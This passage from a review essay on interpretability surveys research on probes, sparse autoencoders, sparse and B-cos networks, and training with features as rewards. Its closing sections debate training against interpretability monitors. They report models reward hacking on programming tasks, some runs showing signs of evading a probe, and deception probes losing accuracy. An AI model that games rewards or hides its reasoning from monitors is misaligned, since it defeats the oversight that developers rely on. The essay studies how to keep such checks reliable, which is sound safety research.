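Each tuned model shared more value neurons with the base model than with the other tuned model. If reinforcement learning had created these neurons, the base model should have shared few of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents information about value, which fits the competence explanation.

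The comparison shows where the units are, but not whether reinforcement learning strengthened their signal. The overlap might also come from coordinates with large activations that the tuned models inherited, in which case it would be weak evidence about value. The result for the next-token probe counts against this explanation, because that probe picked almost entirely different units, with an overlap of 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance.

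Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, followed a related signal, problem difficulty, through training. They trained linear probes to predict difficulty, measured by how often people solved competition maths problems and how often language models solved grade-school ones. Across 60 models, the best probes had rank correlations of 0.88 with the human measure and 0.58 with the model-based one.

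Much of the signal for how hard humans find a problem seems not to depend on the kind of later training. The three highest scores, from 0.878 to 0.884, came from an instruction-tuned model, a maths model and a model trained on the answers of a reasoning model. On coding problems, specialised tuning changed the probe's score by between −0.06 and +0.04.

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 8,890 maths problems and trained new probes on the model saved at each step. As accuracy on test problems rose, the signal for human difficulty grew stronger and the signal for model-based difficulty grew weaker. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the signal for human difficulty, and that difficulty estimates from other models become outdated as a model improves.

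This is better evidence that reinforcement learning changes what can be decoded than a comparison of unrelated models would be. But the reward depended only on whether this model's answers were correct, and the signal that grew was a different quantity. Neither measure of difficulty is the model's own chance of success. One set also contains competition maths and the other grade-school maths, so the contrast may have as much to do with the problems as with the difference between people and models. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will also correlate even if neither causes the other.

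An experiment that separates competence from leaked reward needs a reward that differs from correctness. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for answers in a certain format, right or wrong. They could then probe both copies and the base model for correctness and format, before the answer begins and during it. If the second copy's features predicted format better than those of the other two models, the reward would be the likely cause. The experiment would still need an intervention, because a model that always used the format could represent it as part of writing the answer, not as something that earns reward.

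### Temporal-difference features in a model that learned from text

TD errors seem more closely tied to reinforcement learning than difficulty does, because its standard algorithms use them to learn. But Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found features resembling TD errors in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token.

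The first task was a small game described in the prompt. The model chose left or right, which took it to an apple or an orange, and then chose again. It received its reward, in points, only after the second choice, so a good first choice required looking ahead. The model played 30 rounds, the first seven with random choices. Its weights stayed fixed, and the prompt contained all its earlier choices and points.

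Demircan and colleagues compared the model's play with *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of the future reward for each action and corrects it with the TD error:

δ = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′,a) − Q(s,a), followed by Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that going left is worth 5 points, and finds that the best choice at the apple is worth 9. Going left earns nothing immediately, and γ is 0.99, so δ = 0 + 8.91 − 5 = 3.91. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate for going left rises to about 5.39.

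Q-learning described the model's choices better than a version that considered only immediate points. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of all 80 layers and looked for features that followed the algorithm's TD error. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. When they switched this feature off, the model earned fewer points and played less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the model play less like a Q-learner. That control is weak if the low-correlation feature was rarely active, but the result gives some evidence that the model used the best-matching feature.

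In a second task, the model read the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards rather than random ones. Some features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error, and switching off four of them made the predictions clearly worse.

The third task had no rewards. The model read a list of words generated by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes, where each word stood for a node, and predicted the next word. TD learning can also work here, by estimating how often each node will come up later instead of how much reward will follow. The features had a correlation of up to 0.60 with these TD errors, but at most 0.18 with a simpler signal, how surprising each step was. Switching off the best feature lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent, where the highest possible accuracy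 was 25 per cent.

These results weaken the case that a TD-like feature is evidence of leaked reward. If the model learned only from text, no training reward could have produced the features. The features also tracked points mentioned in the prompt or, in the third task, upcoming nodes. An auditor who found such a feature in a model trained by reinforcement learning would still have to show that it tracks the reward used in training, including when the prompt mentions no reward.

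Demircan and colleagues studied only one language model, used separate SAEs for each task, and note that the match with Q-learning is imperfect. They searched all the layers for the best correlations, which tends to inflate them, although their interventions provide separate evidence. Their results leave open whether reinforcement learning strengthens such features or shifts them towards tracking the training reward. Testing this would require running the same tasks on one model before and after such training.

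### Which features a reward model pays for

Because a reward model is built solely to estimate reward, an auditor already knows that it contains reward information. The auditor instead wants to know which features of an answer raise the estimate.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose scores can be traced to individual features. They first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each sentence so that features would describe the whole sentence rather than a single word. They then removed the layers after it and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the SAE's features, Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Only a small share of the features is active for any answer, so a reader can list everything that contributed to its score.

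GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features. One feature for calculations and programming and another for ethical considerations had positive weights, while one for offensive content and another for harmful advice had negative weights. Such labels can fit loosely. The "ethical considerations" feature was active on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Part of its effect may therefore be to raise the scores of responses that end politely. The "calculations" feature was active on boxed final answers, and its weight would raise the score even when the answer was wrong.

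Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the reward by changing one weight. When they multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing the weight was bound to change the score of any answer in which the feature is active, and could not affect the rest. The test therefore shows only that the feature is selective for preferred answers to safety questions.

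The readable design did not reduce accuracy. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an ordinary reward model with more parameters. But when the researchers replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that random dictionaries did well in their tests.

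Training on preferences may also have changed what the features mean. Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE encoder while they trained the reward model, but they kept training the layers below it. Those layers could lower the loss by activating a feature for anything people preferred, even if it didn't fit the feature's original meaning. Joint training changes the meaning of units in a concept bottleneck model in the same way. GPT-4o described the features as they were after this training, but a few example sentences might not reveal a partial shift in meaning. Comparing each feature's activity on the same texts before and after preference training would show how much it had changed.

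SARM's weights describe only the reward model. The language model trained on its scores may learn only some of what earns reward, but an auditor can still use the weights to decide what to look for. If polite endings earn reward, the auditor can check whether the language model writes more of them after training, and then look for the features responsible.

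## Experiments that train networks to be easier to read

Zhang and colleagues could trace their reward model's scores to individual features because they had designed the model to allow this. Other researchers have tried to make whole networks readable by restricting their structure, such as by removing most of the connections between units. A more controversial approach is to read a network's features during training and use the reading as part of the training signal. This may improve the network's behaviour, but it may also make the reading less reliable.

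### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so a unit's activity depends on nearly everything in the layer before it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections. They trained small language models to predict the next token of Python code, as usual, but after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other units.

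To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. At any level of performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. Both models had the same objective and predicted code about equally well, so the objective can't explain the difference.

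A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model matches the marks with a circuit of 12 nodes (units, or places where a layer reads or writes a number) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model writes.

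Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by disabling nodes. A model could still do the task when only the circuit's nodes were active, but it did much worse when only those nodes were disabled. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. From this, they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

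These successes depended on knowing the task. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some units that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such examples. Even with examples, a researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits the team studied closely, which it had chosen because they seemed simple.

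Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models had smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to be efficient enough for the most capable models.

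Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of a finished dense model at each layer. They then gave both models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for single quotes, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model, but they suggest that a readable model could help auditors find features in the models developers actually use.

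A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore looks for explanations of single weights. It reports them for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in dense ones. This is more informative than the share of all weights, because a weight of zero needs no explanation. If 999 of every 1,000 weights were zero, at least 99.9% of all weights would count as explained, whatever the remaining ones did.

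### B-cos networks

Another approach keeps the connections and changes what each unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results, which gives ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Its output can be large because the weights match the input or simply because the weights are large. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replaced this with

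(ŵ·x) |cos θ|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and B is usually 2. For an input of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees, an ordinary unit with weights of length 1 gives 5 and a B-cos unit gives 2.5. At 0 degrees, both give 10. Since a B-cos unit gets close to its maximum only when its weights and input point the same way, training for high scores on the correct class turns the weights towards the patterns that identify that class.

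Each layer of a B-cos network multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. For a picture x, multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. The row for "dog" holds one weight for each number in the picture, and multiplying each weight by its number gives that number's contribution to the "dog" score. The contributions add up to the score because the network has no offsets. When plotted as an image, the row often looks like the object. A ReLU network has a similar matrix for each input, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains that the entries of this matrix don't generally show how well the weights match the input.

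Even when the contributions in the summary add up exactly to the output, they don't show what the output would be without part of the picture. Suppose a unit with B = 2 has weights (1, 0) and receives the input (3, 4). The cosine between the two is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the summary attributes all of it to the first input number. If the second number were 0, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3. The second number therefore lowers the output by 1.2, even though its contribution in the summary is zero. To learn what a prediction depends on, an auditor still has to change the picture and run the network again.

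Böhle and colleagues' strongest models classified over 80 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, about as many as comparable ordinary networks. But the team had to train them from scratch, which would be very expensive for a foundation model. In *Align Once to Explain*, Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) instead convert vision transformers that have already been trained. They copy the model, replace the copy's layers with B-cos versions, and train it on unlabelled pictures until its representations point in nearly the same directions as the original's, both at the output and at three depths inside the network. About 3 million pictures were enough to bring the copy close to the original SigLIP2, which had been trained on about 10 billion.

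The appendix to *ALign Once to Explain* compares the converted models with the originals and with an earlier conversion method that fine-tunes on labels. The researchers measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on the frozen features. To measure localisation, they put four pictures of different classes in a two-by-two grid and calculated the share of the positive contribution to each class that fell inside that class's picture. An explanation spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

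| Base-size model | ImageNet accuracy, original | Earlier conversion | New conversion | Localisation, original | Localisation, new conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 81.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% | 55.8 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 84.2% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 54.4 | 81.0 |
| DINOv3 | 84.4% | 73.6% | 84.0% | 62.0 | 82.7 |

(The original models' localisation scores use the best separate explanation method tested on them.)

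Classification accuracy fell very slightly, but the converted DINOv3 lost more accuracy in estimating distance, which requires spatial detail. A linear model's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 79 per cent of pixels, down from 87 per cent before the conversion.

Forty-one people also compared pairs of explanations for DINOv3's predictions and chose the one that helped them more. In a model fitted to their choices, the B-cos explanation had a 63.5 per cent chance of being preferred to its closest rival and an 85.3 per cent chance of being preferred to LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each region by hiding parts of the image. But when the researchers deleted the regions that each method rated most important to SigLIP2, the model's confidence fell fastest for LIME. The two tests used different models, so they don't strictly conflict, but they are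 still a reason not to treat people's preferences as evidence that an explanation is accurate. People's confidence about DINOv2's features was a similarly poor guide in Colin and colleagues' study.

B-cos explanations show which pixels mattered, but not which concepts the network used. *FaCT* (2025) finds these concepts by training sparse autoencoders on the layers of a B-cos network, then traces them back to pixels. Converting an existing network to B-cos keeps the effects of the original training objective, because the converted model learns to reproduce the original's representations.

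### Reserving a direction for a concept

A developer who knows which concept an auditor will want to read can give it a fixed place in the network. One way is to choose a direction u before training and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ(u·h − c)²,

where h is the representation, c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An auditor can then read the concept from u·h without having to search for it. Raffin and colleagues did something similar when they reserved two dimensions of their split encoder for a loss that depends on the robot's position, which became very easy to read there.

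The penalty does not stop a network from storing a second copy of c in other directions. Small variations in u·h could also carry information about the task label, as in concept bottleneck models. Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of mixing with concept whitening. To confine a concept to one place, training must also penalise the network whenever the concept can be recovered from the rest of the representation, as Kooi and colleagues did with a second network. Like a probe, this approach works only for concepts that someone has thought to name.

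### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use features to guide training directly, an approach that its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls *intentional design*. It gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths but also teach it to talk like a pirate all the time.

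A sparse autoencoder can separate these effects before training changes the model. Let g be the gradient at one layer, which measures how a small change to the activations would affect the loss. For each feature, Goodfire computes zᵢ(fᵢ·g) at every token, where zᵢ is the feature's activity and fᵢ its direction, and averages the results over the text. A large average means that training on the text would strongly affect that feature. In the example, the affected features included maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then accept the change to maths and reject the rest. Goodfire also imagines a language model doing this for every training example, guided by written principles.

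According to Goodfire, just removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms do work and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients), but its essay gives no results for them. The method also requires feature labels that stay accurate as training changes the model. Goodfire lists changes in what features mean among the hardest unsolved problems.

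### Features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report a Goodfire experiment that uses features in a simpler way. They tried to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, state fewer falsehoods in long answers. Verifying each claim is expensive, since a capable model has to search the web for it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a set of examples and then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Training then worked as follows:

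1. Gemma answers a question. One probe marks the claims that someone could check, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. If the probability is high, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate prompt and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads this response, and probes on the copy's activations estimate the probability that it dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance.
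4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the Gemma that wrote the response. The frozen copy stays the same.

The full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The system also inserted corrections into the answer while the model was writing it. Their effect on what the model wrote next accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. For each suspect claim, the full system also wrote 32 responses and used the probes to choose among them. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 31 per cent fewer false claims. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit came from using the probes while the model was running.

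The probes caught 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent, so it corrected or properly retracted about a third of all its false claims. The probes' main advantage was cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

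Training had few visible side effects. The trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. On ten standard benchmarks, its largest loss was two points, on a test of general knowledge. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9 per cent of 1,000 comparisons. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the model may have learned to match Gemini's errors. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

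They also tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were nearly the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and tests whether the probes still rank responses well, not whether they would detect a change in how the model represents falsehood.

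The probes that detect false claims also remained useful on the trained model. At a fixed threshold, 85 to 88 per cent of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56 to 61 per cent of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues don't give figures for the original model under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether detection got worse. Training had not rewarded the model for affecting these probes.

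This experiment is a mild test of the wider worry because it computes the reward from a frozen copy's activations. Training can affect those activations only by changing the text that the copy reads. The reward is therefore more like a score from an ordinary reward model than a measurement of what the trained model represents. Computing the reward from the trained model's own activations would be a harder test.

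### Whether training should use interpretability

Interpretability lets auditors check a model without relying on its behaviour, and critics of using interpretability in training fear losing this check. Byrnes quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly unwanted thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He wrote that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need to be able to analyse how the model reached that output to tell when it is misbehaving.

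In some experiments, optimising a model against a monitor has made the monitor less reliable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once it becomes a target, and examines whether training can use a probe without losing the ability to detect the behaviour the probe measures.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that research on this question is reasonable and could help safety. Some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals than its behaviour, such as acting for the right reason and not only because it believes someone is watching. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why that measure may use outputs but never activations. He takes seriously the concern that developers who train on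 activations would lose interpretability as an independent test, but points out that it is not yet reliable enough to count on as one.

Nanda is less concerned about training with a fixed probe, because developers can probably train a new one afterwards. If they instead keep retraining the probe as the model changes, the model may end up with features that no probe can easily read. He also expects less harm from using internals to improve coding style than from using them to make a model honest. He presents these views as guesses for researchers to test.

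He thinks opponents of the research mainly fear that AI companies will adopt the technique before anyone knows whether it is safe. He considers this unlikely in the near future because adding interpretability tools to the training of the largest models would be difficult and the benefits are unproven. Others who have discussed this with him think the engineering would take only days.

For Byrnes, whether training makes beliefs harder to read depends on whether the reward can alter the beliefs it reads. He argues that human compassion works by reading beliefs. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to what the person believes, not only to what they see. In his simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, with prediction errors updating beliefs and rewards updating desires. The reward system can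 read beliefs without directly changing them, so learning from reward doesn't directly make them harder to read.

In a language model, the same weights serve beliefs and choices, and a reward can change all of them. Byrnes therefore agrees with the critics that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He defends only research on systems that keep beliefs and choices separate, and even there he expects indirect problems. In a correction of 13 February 2026, he added that rewards could still reinforce a bad plan that the reading missed, although they would not directly create one. Garcin and colleagues' agents showed another indirect effect, in which an objective changed the data and so changed the features of a network it never trained.

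*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post of July 2026, defends some uses in language models. It draws on a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues about the usual reinforcement learning methods. For an answer y with reward R, these methods adjust the weights in the direction

R ∇log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability the model gives to the answer. If a probe supplies part of R, it affects how strongly training reinforces the answer, but the gradient does not pass through the probe. Training therefore never calculates how to change the activations to get a better score from the probe. This removes the most direct pressure on the features, but not Byrnes's problem, because making an answer more likely changes weights that also produce the activations.

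The post also reports encouraging results. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments on four models, strong enough penalties made the models behave honestly without reducing their success at the task. In another study, a penalty based on a probe that was only about 80 per cent accurate stopped a model from cheating on programming problems in every run, though in a minority of runs the model showed signs of evading the probe.

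The post concludes from this evidence that developers may train on some measures if they keep other, uncorrelated measures to check the result. It favours probes over monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because developers can hold back probes trained on other data or at other layers, whereas those monitors can't detect a computation that has moved out of the text. Goodfire proposes a similar division, using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, for training and slower ones, such as activation oracles, for testing.

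However, it is hard to establish how independent two tools are. They may fail on the same cases or become unreliable together, and Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent information. The reserved tool also has to be good enough on its own. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, tools that read activations helped only with models trained in certain ways.

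### Experiments that would separate the views

An experiment could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Researchers would choose a behaviour they can verify independently, such as cheating on a programming test, and give two copies of one model the same training, except that a probe would contribute to the reward of only one copy. They would then try three kinds of probe on both copies: the probe used in training, *held-out* probes trained beforehand on other data or layers, and fresh probes trained afterwards.

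| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training probe gets worse on both copies by the same amount | Training on the task changed the features, whether or not the reward used the probe |
| Only the training probe gets worse, and only on the copy trained with it | The damage is limited to that probe, and independent checks survive |
| Held-out probes also get worse on that copy, but fresh ones work | The old readings no longer fit, but the information is still readable |
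| Fresh probes also do worse on that copy | Training on the probe made the behaviour harder to read in general |

The last result would strongly support the critics, and the second would support the July post's proposal to hold some probes back. If the third were common, developers could still audit the model, but they would need reliable examples to train a new probe. They can collect such examples for cheating that a program can detect, but there may be none for a hidden goal that the model has never openly acted on.

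The copy trained without the probe is necessary because ordinary training can also make probes fail. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, with no probe involved, on programming tasks where a shortcut earned the most reward. According to the July post, the AUC of general deception probes on these models fell from about 0.99, which is near-perfect separation, to between 0.38 and 0.66. A fresh probe trained on examples of the shortcut still detected it perfectly. If an experiment did use a probe in the reward, someone who compared only the models before and after training could blame the probe for the whole decline. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, adding a probe penalty did not make the features change more.

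Taufeeque and colleagues also tried retraining the probe as the model trained, which is the version that worries Nanda most. They found that this made little difference to how often models became honest. The result is relevant to Nanda's concern but doesn't resolve it, because he was asking whether the features would remain readable with other tools.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that developers should evaluate the version of a model from before any training on interpretability, and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. The training can't distort this evaluation, but the evaluation would miss any problem the training introduced. Developers would therefore also need to test the later version, using tools that played no part in training it.
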